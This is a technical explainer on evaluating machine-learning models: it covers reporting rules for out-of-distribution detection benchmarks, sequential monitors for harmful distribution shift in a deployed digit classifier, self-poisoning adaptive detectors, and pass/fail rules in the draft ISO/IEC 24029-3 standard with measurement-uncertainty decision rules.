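- A list of the actual test images, with a rule for known objects in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues show the need for the rule, and De la Jara and colleagues found a photograph that appears in both Places and ImageNet.
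- The detector's settings, and the range of settings its developers tried. Klüttermann and colleagues found that these choices can decide the ranking.
- The data used for tuning, which must share no classes with the OOD test data. Zhang and colleagues report that the first version of OpenOOD broke this rule, so that some detectors had trained on the very classes they were supposed to find unfamiliar.
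- The rule for choosing a checkpoint. Lu and Yan's five-point gain came from a rule that existed only in the code.
- The code that loads the data. In two of the tasks Lu and Yan examined, a labelling error made the detectors learn the anomalous molecules as normal ones.
- A separate result for each OOD data set, with its number of images. Krumpl and colleagues found that the type of OOD data explains more of the variation than anything else. Rozumnyi and colleagues give the standard error of an FPR95 based on n OOD images as at most 1/(2√n), so their 655 images leave a margin of up to 3.9 points either way at 95% confidence.
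- The definition of FPR95 in words, including which class the 95% refers to, since Tajwar and colleagues and OpenOOD use different names for the same number.
- The signal computed for every test image. Lu and Yan released the outputs of each run so that others could check the results without retraining. With such a file, another laboratory can calculate either version of FPR95, apply its own acceptance limit, and leave out any image that later turns out to have the wrong label.

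## A deployed model checked for harmful changes in its data

Unlike a benchmark's images, a deployed model's inputs can change over time. Suppose a postal company uses a classifier to read handwritten digits on envelopes. Before release, the classifier misread 800 of 10,000 labelled digits, an error rate of 8%. Since then, the scanner has aged, and the company has won customers in a region where people write sevens with a crossbar. The company needs an alarm when the stream as a whole has changed enough to matter, rather than for every odd digit, and this calls for a shift signal.

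### Three ways to compare new data with old

A two-sample test assumes that the reference data and the new data come from the same distribution. It then calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. A p-value below 0.05 usually triggers the alarm.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per input, such as the classifier's highest probability. For every possible value z, it finds the share of old inputs at or below z and the share of new inputs at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

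Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose the model's highest digit probability is 0.9 or less for 20% of the old digits and 23% of the new ones. If the gap is smaller at every other cutoff, Z is 0.03. To use several numbers per input, the tester runs a separate KS test on each number and divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With ten digit probabilities, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.005, so a p-value below 0.005 on any one test indicates a change.

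Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many numbers at once. It uses a kernel k, a function that is near 1 for similar inputs and near 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the two groups are alike, inputs resemble members of the other group as much as members of their own, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original one.

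The third method trains a domain classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using half of each group, then tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. With 200 held-out inputs, 116 correct answers would have a p-value of about 0.014. Unlike the other two methods, this one also shows the tester which inputs look most typical of the new data.

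Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They simulated ten types of shift, including added noise, rotated images and missing classes, and altered between 10% and 100% of the affected data. The table shows the share of simulated shifts each method detected at a 5% significance level, by number of new images. The autoencoder is a network that compresses images, and it was left untrained in this comparison.

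| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on an autoencoder's features | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall was also the most convenient, because it uses probabilities that a deployed classifier already produces. MMD has no result for 10,000 images because the computation it needs grows with the square of the sample size. The domain classifier did badly on small samples because it has to train on half of each sample.

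Detection rates for individual shifts varied widely around these averages. With 10,000 images, KS tests on the classifier's probabilities detected strong noise every time but faint noise only 10% of the time. When the researchers altered only a tenth of the images, the same tests detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that single-input detectors may suit such cases better.

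### Why a large sample flags harmless changes

Two-sample tests detect smaller differences as the samples grow, but they don't measure whether those differences matter. With two samples of equal size n, the KS test at the 5% level flags any gap between their empirical cumulative distributions above about 1.36 × √(2/n).

| Images in each sample | Smallest gap that the KS test flags |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 |
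| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 |

The test would usually miss the gap of 0.03 in the postal example with 1,000 digits, but would probably flag it with 10,000. The effect on the error rate could be small. Suppose the classifier misreads 25% of the digits to which it gives a highest probability of 0.9 or less, and 3.75% of the others. If the share of these uncertain digits rises from 20% to 23%, the overall error rate rises from 8.0% to 8.6%. Few companies would retrain a model for that, but with a million digits a day the test would flag even smaller changes.

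Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a real shift between MNIST's training and test sets, which researchers had treated as random samples of the same data. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training set. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the difference did not harm the classifier. In another test, the reference data showed 100 objects from one side and the new data showed them from the other. The methods detected this shift too, but it did not reduce the classifier's accuracy either.

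One proposed way to distinguish harmful from harmless shifts is to label the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, then check the deployed model's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. It is a sensible check after an alarm, but because it uses the most extreme images in the batch, it may overstate the loss of accuracy on the rest.

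### An alarm for rising error

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that the alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful. In their example, two classes are well separated, and the share of one falls from 70% to 30%. A two-sample test would easily flag this change, but the best classifier's error would rise only from about 2% to 3%.

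Their method tracks a loss, a score for how bad each prediction is. The loss can be any measure with a known minimum and maximum. For the digit reader it is 1 for a misread digit and 0 for a correct one, so the average loss is the error rate. The test uses three quantities:

- The baseline risk, R₀, is the model's expected loss on data like the reference data.
- The running risk, R̄_t, is the average of the expected losses on the first t inputs after release.
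- The tolerance, ε, is the largest increase that the operator is willing to accept.

The null hypothesis is that the running error R̄_t stays at or below R₀ + ε, the baseline error plus the tolerance, at every time t. For the digit reader, with a baseline of 8% and a tolerance of 3 points, that limit is 11%. The null hypothesis therefore still holds if the running error falls, or rises only to 10%, however much the images have changed.

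Neither risk is known exactly. The monitor therefore computes an upper confidence bound U₀ on the baseline and a lower confidence bound L_t on the running risk, and raises an alarm when

L_t > U₀ + ε

If U₀ is wrong with probability at most δ_S, and L_t is ever wrong with probability at most δ_T, the probability of a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. This limit covers the monitor's entire life, whereas an image detector's false alarm rate applies to each input.

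### Checking after every input

An ordinary confidence bound holds for one check at a sample size chosen in advance. A company that checks every day and stops at the first alarm is more likely to get a false alarm. If it ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm probability, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

The monitor could use a stricter threshold for each successive check, but simple corrections of this kind ignore the fact that consecutive checks share most of their data. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed in simulations that these corrections are valid but make the test less sensitive than necessary.

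They use a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets that the error rate is above 11%. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, which is multiplied by 1.89 after each misread digit and by 0.89 after each correct one. If the true error rate is 11%, the average multiplier is 0.11 × 1.89 + 0.89 × 0.89 = 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40, no matter how often anyone checks.

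A capital of 40 is therefore evidence against an error rate of 11% or less, with a false alarm probability of at most 2.5%. Repeating the game for every possible error rate gives the lower bound L_t, the lowest rate not yet ruled out.

The version that Podkopaev and Ramdas use assumes a constant error rate after release. For data that keep drifting, they use a different confidence sequence, the empirical-Bernstein bound, which allows the error rate to change from one input to the next. Both versions assume independent inputs. The same person writes all the digits on an envelope, so those digits aren't independent, and the postal company should sample one digit per envelope.

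### A baseline of 8% and a tolerance of 3 points

Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm and divides it equally between the two bounds. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the upper bound on the baseline:

U₀ = 0.08 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 10,000)) = 0.094

Adding the tolerance gives an alarm threshold of 12.4%, which is 1.4 points above the intended limit because the company doesn't know the baseline exactly.

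Clerks then label a random sample of incoming digits. A simple form of the empirical-Bernstein bound is

L_t = average loss − [ln(1/δ_T) + ψ(λ) V_t] / (λt), where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

V_t is the sum of the squared differences between each loss and the average of the losses before it. The company must fix λ, a constant between 0 and 1, in advance. A smaller λ gives tighter bounds late in the run but looser bounds early. Podkopaev and Ramdas average over many values to avoid choosing one.

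With λ = 0.2 and an observed error rate of 20%, the monitor gives these results:

| Labelled digits | Misread digits | Lower bound on running error | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 8.9% | No |
| 300 | 60 | 12.0% | No |
| 400 | 80 | 13.5% | Yes |

The observed error rate is far above 11% in every row, but only the last row has enough data to rule out chance. The typical delay depends heavily on the size of the increase. If the error rate rises on the first day and then stays constant, the same formula gives the following approximate delays.

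| New error rate | Labelled digits before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 12% | No alarm expected |
| 14% | 7,400 |
| 16% | 880 |
| 20% | 320 |
| 30% | 120 |

If clerks label 100 digits a day, an error rate of 16% would continue for nearly nine days before triggering the alarm. An error rate of 12% exceeds the company's limit but would probably never trigger the alarm, because it is below the 12.4% threshold. A larger reference sample would narrow the gap between the limit and the threshold.

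The delay is much longer if the harmful change starts late. Suppose the error rate stays at 8% for the first 10,000 labelled digits and then jumps to 20%. The earlier results hold the average down, so the running error doesn't pass 12.4% until at least 5,700 digits later. This delay is a serious weakness if the running risk is used to detect sudden failures, but it suits an operator who wants to detect lasting decline.

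As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every input and raising an alarm when any test does. The guarantee is then that a false alarm takes at least 1/δ inputs on average, where δ is each test's false alarm probability. A δ of 5% would guarantee an average of only 20 inputs. To guarantee 100,000, the company would need δ = 0.00001, which would make each test roughly three times slower. Another option is to monitor the current error rate instead of its average. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) develops betting tests that do this for changing data streams.

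### Experiments with true labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their monitor on a small network trained on clean MNIST digits. They fed in clean or altered digits in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 points, and repeated each run 50 times. Of the alterations tested, only translation (moving the digits within the frame) was consistently harmful, and five retrained networks gave the same result. People would probably consider translation the mildest alteration, since the digits remain legible.

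They also monitored a CIFAR-10 classifier that outputs a set of possible labels designed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. The images had three levels of artificial fog, and the monitor was set to tolerate a 5-point drop in coverage (how often the set includes the right label). Only the thickest fog consistently raised an alarm. A two-sample test with enough images would presumably have flagged all three levels.

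Conformal test martingales are sequential tests of the assumption that all inputs in a stream come from one distribution. In the simulations, they behaved much the same under slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift. They also failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first input, because all the inputs then came from the same shifted distribution. The risk monitor doesn't have this problem because it compares the stream with a fixed baseline.

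The method's main drawback is that it needs labels. They can arrive late or cover only some of the inputs, but the labelled inputs must represent the rest. If the clerks label only the digits that are hard for the classifier, the monitor will overestimate the error rate.

### Replacing the labels with an error estimator

Some operators can't wait for labels. A bank, for example, may not learn for years whether a borrower repaid a loan. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict how wrong the deployed model is on each input.

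The monitor uses the error estimator to flag inputs with a high predicted error, because averaging the predicted errors works poorly when the estimator is inaccurate. The cutoffs are chosen on labelled data so that the estimator catches as many truly high errors as possible while at most 20% of its flags are wrong. After release, the monitor tracks how many inputs it flags.

Suppose the estimator flags 10% of the labelled digits, made up of 8% that the classifier misread and 2% that it read correctly. After release, it flags 17% of digits. If it still wrongly flags at most 2% of digits, the classifier must be misreading at least 15%, before allowing for sampling error. The more sensitive of the two tests compares this 15% with the original 8%.

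The false alarm guarantee assumes that, on average over time, the share of inputs the estimator flags wrongly does not rise above its level in the reference data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings, and argue that a large one would require a shift specifically toward inputs that look difficult but are easy. This seems too optimistic for the digit reader. Crossed sevens could look strange to the estimator and still be easy for the classifier, and nobody would discover this without labels. The estimator also uses only the inputs, so it cannot detect a pure concept shift.

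The tests covered more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, so ranking inputs by likely error needs much less accuracy than predicting the error itself.

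A more realistic test used US census data. The researchers trained a model for each state and Puerto Rico on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other regions and to later years. The shift began at input 3,300. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average at input 3,727, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 1%. An alarm from this monitor is therefore quite reliable, but the monitor missed more than half of the harmful shifts, so a lack of alarms is weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

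### A few labels and many predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two approaches. A second model supplies labels for a large number of inputs, and a small number of true labels corrects its mistakes:

estimated risk = η × (apparent loss on unlabelled inputs) + (true loss on labelled inputs) − η × (apparent loss on labelled inputs)

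The apparent loss is the loss computed with the second model's labels, and η controls how much the estimate relies on them. For example, suppose the second model disagrees with the digit reader on 14% of unlabelled digits. On the labelled digits, it disagrees on 11%, and the digit reader's true error rate is 12%. With η = 1, the estimate is 14% + 12% − 11% = 15%.

The estimate is correct on average even if the second model is inaccurate, because that model's systematic mistakes appear in both the first and last terms and cancel. The false alarm guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the second model's accuracy, but it does require that the labelled and unlabelled inputs at each step come from the same distribution and that the operator choose η using only earlier data.

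In the first experiment, the researchers monitored a CIFAR-10 classifier while gradually adding noise to the images. Each time step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. In the second, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, and a larger one supplied the extra labels. The last column gives the alarm time with true labels alone.

| Task | Error exceeds the limit | Alarm with labels and predictions | Alarm with labels only |
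|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay in raising an alarm by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. Better labelling models shortened it further in the question task, where the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Among runs where the error stayed within the limit, the share with a false alarm was below the 15% target. A monitor that uses no labels, from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), never raised an alarm in the image task.

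These delays would be longer under a stricter limit on false alarms. Unless stated otherwise, Zhang, Cai and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, five times the postal company's limit.

Predictions can also fail to help, because the confidence bound has to allow for a wider range of estimates. With η = 1, one step's estimate can lie anywhere between −1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1. Suppose the digit reader receives 15 unlabelled digits for each labelled one, the apparent and true errors have a correlation of 0.8, and λ takes the best value for each case. By the paper's delay formula, the monitor would then detect an error rate of 16% after about 720 labelled digits instead of 880. For an error rate of 20%, it would need about 265 with or without the predictions. The unlabelled data are therefore most useful for detecting small increases in the error rate.

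### Detectors that poison themselves

Another response to changing data is to update the detector too. Some OOD detectors keep a memory bank of examples and update it from the stream of unlabelled inputs. One type adds the most unusual inputs in each batch to a bank of outliers, then flags new inputs that resemble them.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. If the bank takes the most unusual tenth of every batch, it does so even when a batch contains only ordinary digits, perhaps taking the crossed sevens. Other crossed sevens then resemble known "outliers", so the detector is more likely to add them too.

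Let ρ be the share of the bank that doesn't belong there. Balachandran found that the share of wrong additions in a batch closely follows the line a + bρ. If b is below 1, the bank settles where the two shares are equal, at ρ = a / (1 − b), capped at 1. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, ρ would be only 10%. The measured values, about 0.05 for a and 0.945 for b, give 91%.

The experiments covered 96 combinations of models and data sets for images, text and documents. When outliers came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, more than 90% of the outlier bank consisted of ordinary inputs. Updating the detector lowered its AUROC by 0.163 on average, and by 0.114 in a repeat with new random seeds. Rarer outliers made the problem worse because more batches contained none. With 1% outliers in bursts, detection got worse in all 96 combinations.

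A detector that adds the most normal-looking inputs to a bank of ordinary examples can make the opposite mistake and gradually learn to accept outliers. The average loss here was much smaller, at 0.026.

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, breaks the loop by never using the bank to decide what enters it. It uses a frozen signal to compare each candidate with a frozen set of ordinary inputs collected before release, and admits only those with a very low conformal p-value (about 0.006 or less in the main settings). At most 11.1% of entries were wrong in the main experiments. However, WARDEN ranks inputs by the frozen signal, so its AUROC is the same as without a bank. At an equal limit on false alarms, it typically detected fewer outliers than the frozen signal alone, so the experiments support not adapting the bank more than they support adapting it safely.

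A frozen detector's alarm threshold goes out of date as the data drifts. Detectors calibrated for a 10% false alarm rate had a rate of 19.4% on drifted data. A second procedure, CDC, resets the threshold using the unlabelled stream. If at most 5% of the stream is OOD, at least 95% is ordinary, so the detector can flag 9.5% of all inputs without exceeding a 10% false alarm rate, even if every flagged input is ordinary. With an extra margin for sampling error, the average false alarm rate fell to 4.2%, but the detectors typically caught only two thirds as many outliers as they would have with an ideal threshold.

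Balachandran proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Ordinary inputs that have become more extreme can produce exactly the same unlabelled stream as new outliers that resemble extreme ordinary inputs, so only labels can distinguish the two cases. If the outliers make up 5% of the stream, a method that limits false alarms to 10% in the first case can catch at most 69% of the outliers in the second.

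### What counts as a pass

The digit reader passes only if the company can show that an upper bound on its error rate is below the limit. A month without an alarm is not enough, because an error rate of 12% would probably never trigger one. If the reader misreads 8% of about 2,050 labelled digits, Hoeffding's inequality gives 97.5% confidence that its error rate is below a fixed limit of 11%. This calculation is valid for one check at a sample size chosen in advance.

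The company can also test the monitor before release by replaying recorded streams with known labels. It could require the monitor to detect an error rate of 20% within 500 labelled digits in at least 90% of replays. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm probability is below 5%, the company would have to run the monitor on 59 independent harmless streams without an alarm.

To repeat the test, another laboratory would need the same streams in the same order, because the running risk depends on how long the model worked well before the change. It would also need the labelled reference data, the loss, the tolerance, the false alarm probability assigned to each bound, and the formula and settings for the confidence sequence. The record should include how the clerks chose which digits to label and when their labels arrived. If the monitor uses a second model or a memory bank, the laboratory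 would also need the exact version of that model or the contents of the bank at the start of the test.

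## The draft ISO/IEC standard that fixes pass/fail limits in advance

The postal company was free to choose its 3-point tolerance. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, would require developers to set such a limit before the test and justify it in writing. The draft, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers statistical tests of robustness in neural networks. ISO (2025) describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances.

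The draft is dated 8 December 2025. National standards bodies then collected comments and voted. ELOT's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026) lists a comment period in Greece from 2 February to 27 March 2026. The Serbian institute's page, ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, gives 28 April as the end of the vote. ISO lists the document as under development, at the stage "close of voting".

According to ISO's *Stage codes*, the draft can now go back to its committee, go to a second vote, become a final draft or be dropped. It needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, followed by another vote on the final draft, according to ISO's *International Standards in process* (2026). None of these listings gives the result of the first vote, and StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI* still labels the document a draft international standard (DIS). Its requirements could therefore still change.

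### German inside and outside the domain

ISO divides robustness into in-domain robustness, which concerns unusual conditions within the system's intended domain of use, and OOD robustness, which concerns conditions that typically occur outside it. The draft's example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Distant voices, a poor microphone or a corrupted audio file test its in-domain robustness. So do technical terms borrowed from English, which are unusual but still part of German. Austrian German tests its OOD robustness, because some of its words and pronunciations differ.

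A change in the mix of speakers also counts as an OOD condition. Suppose the recogniser correctly transcribes 96% of women's sentences and 90% of men's. If the share of men rises from the 50% the developers intended to 80%, accuracy falls from 93% to 91.2%, even though every voice is of a familiar kind.

The tester has to decide how far outside the domain to test. The test could cover only Austrian German, add Swiss German, or include every form of German spoken outside Germany. ISO points out that testing on Austrian German doesn't mean the developers designed the system for it. Users can learn from the result what to expect if they use the system on Austrian German anyway. A failed OOD test may therefore be a reason to warn Austrian customers rather than withdraw the product.

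The division also depends on how the developer describes the domain. If the developer writes "German" instead of "German as spoken in Germany", Austrian speech is in-domain. A developer could use a narrow description to move a known weakness out of the main performance test, so a buyer should read the description before the result.

### Three rules for passing

The draft contains three procedures that end in a pass or a fail. In each, the tester must set a limit beforehand, taking into account the task, the domain, the specific use and existing good practice. The system passes if the measured number is below that limit. The draft calls this acceptance limit a threshold, but it is different from an alarm threshold.

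| Rule | What the tester measures | Example for the speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance on in-domain data minus performance on OOD data | Accuracy on German speakers minus accuracy on Austrian speakers |
| Share of failed test instances | Percentage of single tests in which the system doesn't respond as required | Percentage of recordings whose transcript changes when the tester adds background noise |
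| Probability of violation | Estimated probability that a random disturbance breaks a stated requirement | Probability that random microphone noise changes the transcript |

ISO considers the performance drop especially useful for measuring OOD robustness. The main weakness of this measure is that a poor system can pass more easily than a good one. If the limit is a drop of 8 percentage points, a recogniser whose accuracy falls from 94% to 85% fails, while one that falls from 80% to 74% passes, although it is less accurate on both in-distribution and OOD data. A buyer would also need to set a minimum OOD accuracy.

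The share of failed instances is a suitable measure when the tester understands a condition well enough to imitate it. In one of the draft's examples, the tester swaps neighbouring letters in a text to imitate typing errors and checks whether the output changes. In another, the tester adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that a sentiment classifier doesn't become much less confident that the text is positive. These tests need no correct labels because they compare two outputs of the same system. But they don't measure accuracy, since a speech recogniser passes if it produces the same wrong transcript with and without noise.

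The third rule covers failures that may be too rare to find by simple sampling. Suppose one noise pattern in a million changes the transcript. A tester who draws patterns at random would need several million to see a few failures. Multi-level splitting, one of the methods in the draft, splits the search into stages. The tester estimates what share of patterns bring the recogniser one step closer to a different transcript, then what share of those bring it another step closer. If the share is one in ten at each of six stages, multiplying them gives one in a million, and each stage needs only a modest sample. ISO notes that such statistical methods can find actual counterexamples but, unlike some formal proofs, give no guarantee.

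The rule that limits be set in advance also has a loophole. Developers should set limits when they first plan the system, but if they don't, they can do so during development, using a baseline measurement of performance. They must also add limits for risks they discover along the way. A developer could therefore see a 7-point drop in an early trial and then choose a limit of 8 points. Keeping the final test data unused until the limit is on record would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the developer could still estimate the final result from the early trial.

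### Methods that only compare models

ISO recommends using two other kinds of method only to compare models. Separability methods estimate the smallest disturbance that could change a network's decision. Curvature methods measure how simple a shape the network's outputs form, on the theory that simpler shapes mean greater robustness. Neither measure has an obvious pass mark. For example, a curvature of 0.3 may be better than 0.5, but it doesn't correspond to any particular number of wrong transcripts.

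Cross-validation has a similar role. The developer trains the network several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and tests it on the omitted part. ISO considers this only a rough estimate of how well performance will hold up, but useful for comparing algorithms. Like other tests on held-out data, it can't show how the network performs on Austrian speakers if the data includes none.

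### When the detector is on trial

A system can also achieve robustness with human help, for instance by handing over to an operator when it detects unusual conditions. ISO allows the assessment of such a system to focus on OOD detection, which it defines as flagging inputs that are completely outside the system's input distribution. This is narrower than its definition of OOD robustness. A detector could be excellent by this definition and still miss the change from 50% to 80% male speakers, because no single recording falls outside the input distribution.

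The draft does not prescribe a detection signal or an alarm threshold, and it has no separate pass rule for the detector. A tester could adapt the share of failed instances to the detector, but would need separate limits for missed OOD inputs and false alarms.

The draft does include entropy and Monte Carlo dropout, but as ways to assess the network itself. Low entropy across all predictions supposedly suggests greater robustness. Relying on this is risky because a classifier can be confident and wrong, as one was when it labelled the hand X-ray a husky.

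### What the developer has to document

To define the domain, the developer must describe the intended use and its relevant attributes, and state whether the test concerns in-domain or OOD robustness. For an OOD test, the developer must either name alternative domains, such as Austrian German, or give criteria for what counts as atypical. Some methods also require a precise description of the correct response, such as an unchanged transcript.

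The developer must explain and justify how it chose, generated or altered the test items, including any software it used. The normal data must represent the intended domain. When the tester compares two separate sets, the main difference between them must be the condition under test. If the German recordings came from a studio and the Austrian ones from telephones, the drop would combine the effects of dialect and telephone.

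The developer must also justify every limit. If it divides the domain into parts, it must justify the division and check each part against its own limit. It must test disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, such as an Austrian speaker in a noisy room. After release, it must regularly collect new data and apply the same limits. Sequential monitors address the problem raised by these repeated checks.

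Another laboratory could reconstruct much of the test from these records, but the draft doesn't explicitly require the developer to record the number of test items, the confidence level or the rule for handling sampling error. The same measurement can pass or fail depending on that rule.

### A 7-point drop against an 8-point limit

Suppose the recogniser correctly transcribes 94% of 2,000 German recordings and 87% of 500 Austrian recordings. The drop is 7 percentage points, so the recogniser passes if the limit is 8.

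A different 500 Austrian recordings would have given a slightly different result. The standard error of the drop measures this variation:

SE = √(0.94 × 0.06 / 2,000 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 500) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points

The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.645 standard errors above the measured drop, at about 9.6 points. The true drop could therefore easily exceed 8 points, so the test hasn't shown that the recogniser meets the limit. The draft's pass clauses don't require such a bound. One of its methods for estimating the probability of violation is a hypothesis test, but even for that method, the pass clause only compares a probability with the limit.

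More data would narrow the margin. If the measured drop stayed at 7 points, the tester would need about 12,900 Austrian recordings to bring the upper bound down to 8. Part of the uncertainty comes from the German recordings, so with 10,000 of those, about 3,600 Austrian ones would be enough.

The draft describes paired data, in which two samples differ only in the condition under test, such as the same recording with and without noise. Pairing reduces the number of samples needed because a difficult sentence is difficult in both versions. If noise spoils 8% of the transcripts and happens to correct 1%, the drop is again 7 points, but about 2,300 pairs would bring the upper bound on the drop down to 8. Dialects are harder to pair, since an Austrian and a German reading the same sentence also have different voices.

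These calculations assume independent recordings. If each speaker reads ten sentences, and results from the same speaker have a correlation of 0.2, the 500 Austrian recordings provide about as much information as 179 independent ones. If the German set has the same structure, the upper bound rises to 11.4 points. No formula corrects for a poor choice of speakers, such as 50 people all from Vienna.

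### Who bears the risk of a wrong verdict

Laboratories that test scales or chemicals have long faced the same problem. They use a decision rule, which determines how measurement uncertainty affects the verdict. ILAC, the global association for organisations that accredit laboratories, explains the main options in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). It revised the guidelines after a 2017 standard for laboratories introduced requirements on decision rules.

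ILAC distinguishes a tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from an acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The draft's pass rules work by simple acceptance, in which the two limits are equal. Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk", because a product measured exactly at the limit can have up to a 50% chance of being outside it.

The alternative is a guard band, a safety margin between the two limits. Requiring the upper confidence bound to stay below 8 points creates one. With 2,000 German and 500 Austrian recordings, the system then passes only if the measured drop is at most about 5.5 points. The table below gives the approximate chance of passing under each rule.

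| True drop | Chance of passing on the measured drop | Chance of passing on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | over 99% | 85% |
| 6 points | 90% | 37% |
| 8 points | 50% | 6% |
| 10 points | 12% | under 1% |

The first rule passes one in eight recognisers with a true drop of 10 points, and their users bear the consequences. The second almost never does so, but it rejects most recognisers with a true drop of 6 points, which meet the requirement. That cost falls on the developer, who can reduce it by testing more recordings. (At 8 points the chance is 6% instead of the intended 5% because the bound is approximate.)

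Dividing the domain makes errors more common under both rules. Suppose a developer tests ten dialects separately, each with 500 recordings and a true drop of 6 points. If the results are independent, the chance of passing all ten is 35% when the limit applies to the measured drops and close to zero when it applies to the upper bounds.

A guard band can also protect the party being tested from being wrongly failed. ILAC gives the example of speeding tickets, where the police must be highly confident that the driver exceeded the limit. Anti-doping laboratories likewise add the guard band to the permitted level instead of subtracting it. A regulator who wanted to ban the recogniser might have to show that the lower bound on its drop exceeds 8 points.

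#### A third verdict

Under a three-way rule, the system passes if the upper bound is at or below the limit and fails if the lower bound is above it. Otherwise, the result is "inconclusive".

| Correct Austrian transcripts, out of 500 | Measured drop | Lower and upper bounds | Measured drop only | Upper bound | Three-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 445 | 5 points | 2.5 to 7.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
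| 435 | 7 points | 4.4 to 9.6 | Pass | Fail | Inconclusive |
| 425 | 9 points | 6.2 to 11.8 | Fail | Fail | Inconclusive |
| 410 | 12 points | 9.0 to 15.0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The third verdict avoids treating weak evidence as proof of success or failure, but it doesn't settle who bears the risk. Users bear it if the product stays on sale during further testing, and the developer bears it if the product has to wait. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* covers test results and their uncertainty, including sampling, but explicitly leaves out how to act on an inconclusive result, so the parties have to agree on that themselves.

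They should also limit the number of attempts, because each new test is another chance to pass by luck.

ILAC's own scheme has four verdicts. With a guard band equal to the usual 95% uncertainty, about 3.2 points here, a drop of 7 points is a "conditional pass" and a drop of 9 points is a "conditional fail". The buyer can then see which side of the limit the measurement fell on, which isn't clear from a verdict of "inconclusive".

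*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) uses three verdicts for tests of generative AI: "pass", "fail" and "cannot be determined". Experts record the criteria and their weights before the test, and software rejects any pass or fail without attached evidence. The method reports performance separately from coverage, which is the weighted share of criteria judged pass or fail. Suppose the criteria are Austrian German, with a weight of 3, and Swiss and Belgian German, with a weight of 1 each. A developer that tested only the last two could report a 100% pass rate, but its coverage would be 40%.

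A test could reach 100% coverage without determining anything, because "cannot be determined" counts as covered. The experts also judge how much evidence is enough, so the method doesn't replace a sample-size calculation.

A cautious certification rule can change many conclusions. In *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, Kim (2026) checked whether the most accurate forecasting model was still the best choice after accounting for the cost of acting on its forecasts. In 155 of 362 comparisons, another model appeared better. Kim certified such a reversal only if it passed several checks, including one based on a confidence interval and one on the amount of supporting data, and none of the 155 passed them all. Kim also reduced the data behind reversals that had been certified elsewhere, and none stayed certified with 20 or fewer repetitions.

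Kim's protocol certifies that a model is the wrong choice only when this is proven, so a case without certification isn't necessarily safe. A safety test needs the opposite default, allowing release only when a pass is proven.

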